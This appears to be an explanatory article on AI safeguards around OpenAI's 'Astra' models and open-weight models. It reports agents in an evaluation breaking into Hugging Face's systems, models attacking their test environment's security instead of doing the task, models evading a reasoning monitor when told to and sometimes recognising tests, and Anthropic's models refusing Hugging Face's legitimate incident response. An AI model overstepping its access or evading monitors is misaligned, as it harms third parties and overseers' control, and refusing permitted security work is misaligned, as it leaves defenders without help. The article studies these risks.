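OpenAI has some evidence that its combined safeguards are hard to beat. One part of its automated attack testing on Astra used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a chip widely used for AI. The automated attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards and were told which one had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious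 one.

### When the model itself causes the harm

Filters against misuse look for people trying to do harm. They don't show whether the model would do harm by itself.

Earlier in 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treats this kind of unauthorised action as a separate risk from misuse, because it can happen without a malicious user. It can also happen inside the company developing the model, before there are any customer requests to filter.

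After the incident, OpenAI tested whether models given similar tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

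These results are encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI itself warns that a model with no failures in such tests may still fail elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

One reply is that a filter can stop a harmful action no matter who started it. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That seems plausible, since an attack on a company's servers may look much the same whether a criminal or a confused agent starts it. But the evaluation ran without those safeguards, as tests of a model's full abilities often do. That left the model's own behaviour as the main protection, as it would be when filters are lifted for a trusted user.

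OpenAI's monitor for catching unauthorised actions by Astra reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It runs while the agent works, so some harm can happen before it steps in. It also doesn't cover every use of the model. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't connect the steps of a task or pause the task automatically.

A monitor like this faces a problem that a spam filter doesn't. If a capable model were hiding something, it could choose the moments and methods that the monitor was most likely to miss. The two layers would then fail together, and the second would add nothing. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes could. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests, and Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the trend.

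OpenAI describes alignment as the main way to make models behave well, and writes that monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Its goal is for future models never to trigger these safeguards.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals the weights of a closed one can run it without a filter. Learned refusals are part of the weights, which is a strong argument for training the model to refuse. But further training can remove them, so they offer limited protection against someone with the skill and equipment to retrain the model.

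Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss this approach for models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2, whose developers removed data on dangerous pathogens before training. Filtering could protect a model even after someone downloads it, although, judging by their title, Wei and colleagues see limits to the method.

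A business that runs an open model for its own customers can add an open filter. LatchBio tested such filters without other safeguards on 33 hazardous biology problems and 40 legitimate research tasks, and concluded that they do not stop dangerous work. The test doesn't show how a large company's full set of safeguards would perform, but a small business may have few other safeguards.

Open models also help people whom filters wrongly block. While Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused. According to Fortune, the company then turned to an open-source Chinese model. It isn't clear whether a classifier or the model itself caused the refusals, but the effect on the security team was much the same.
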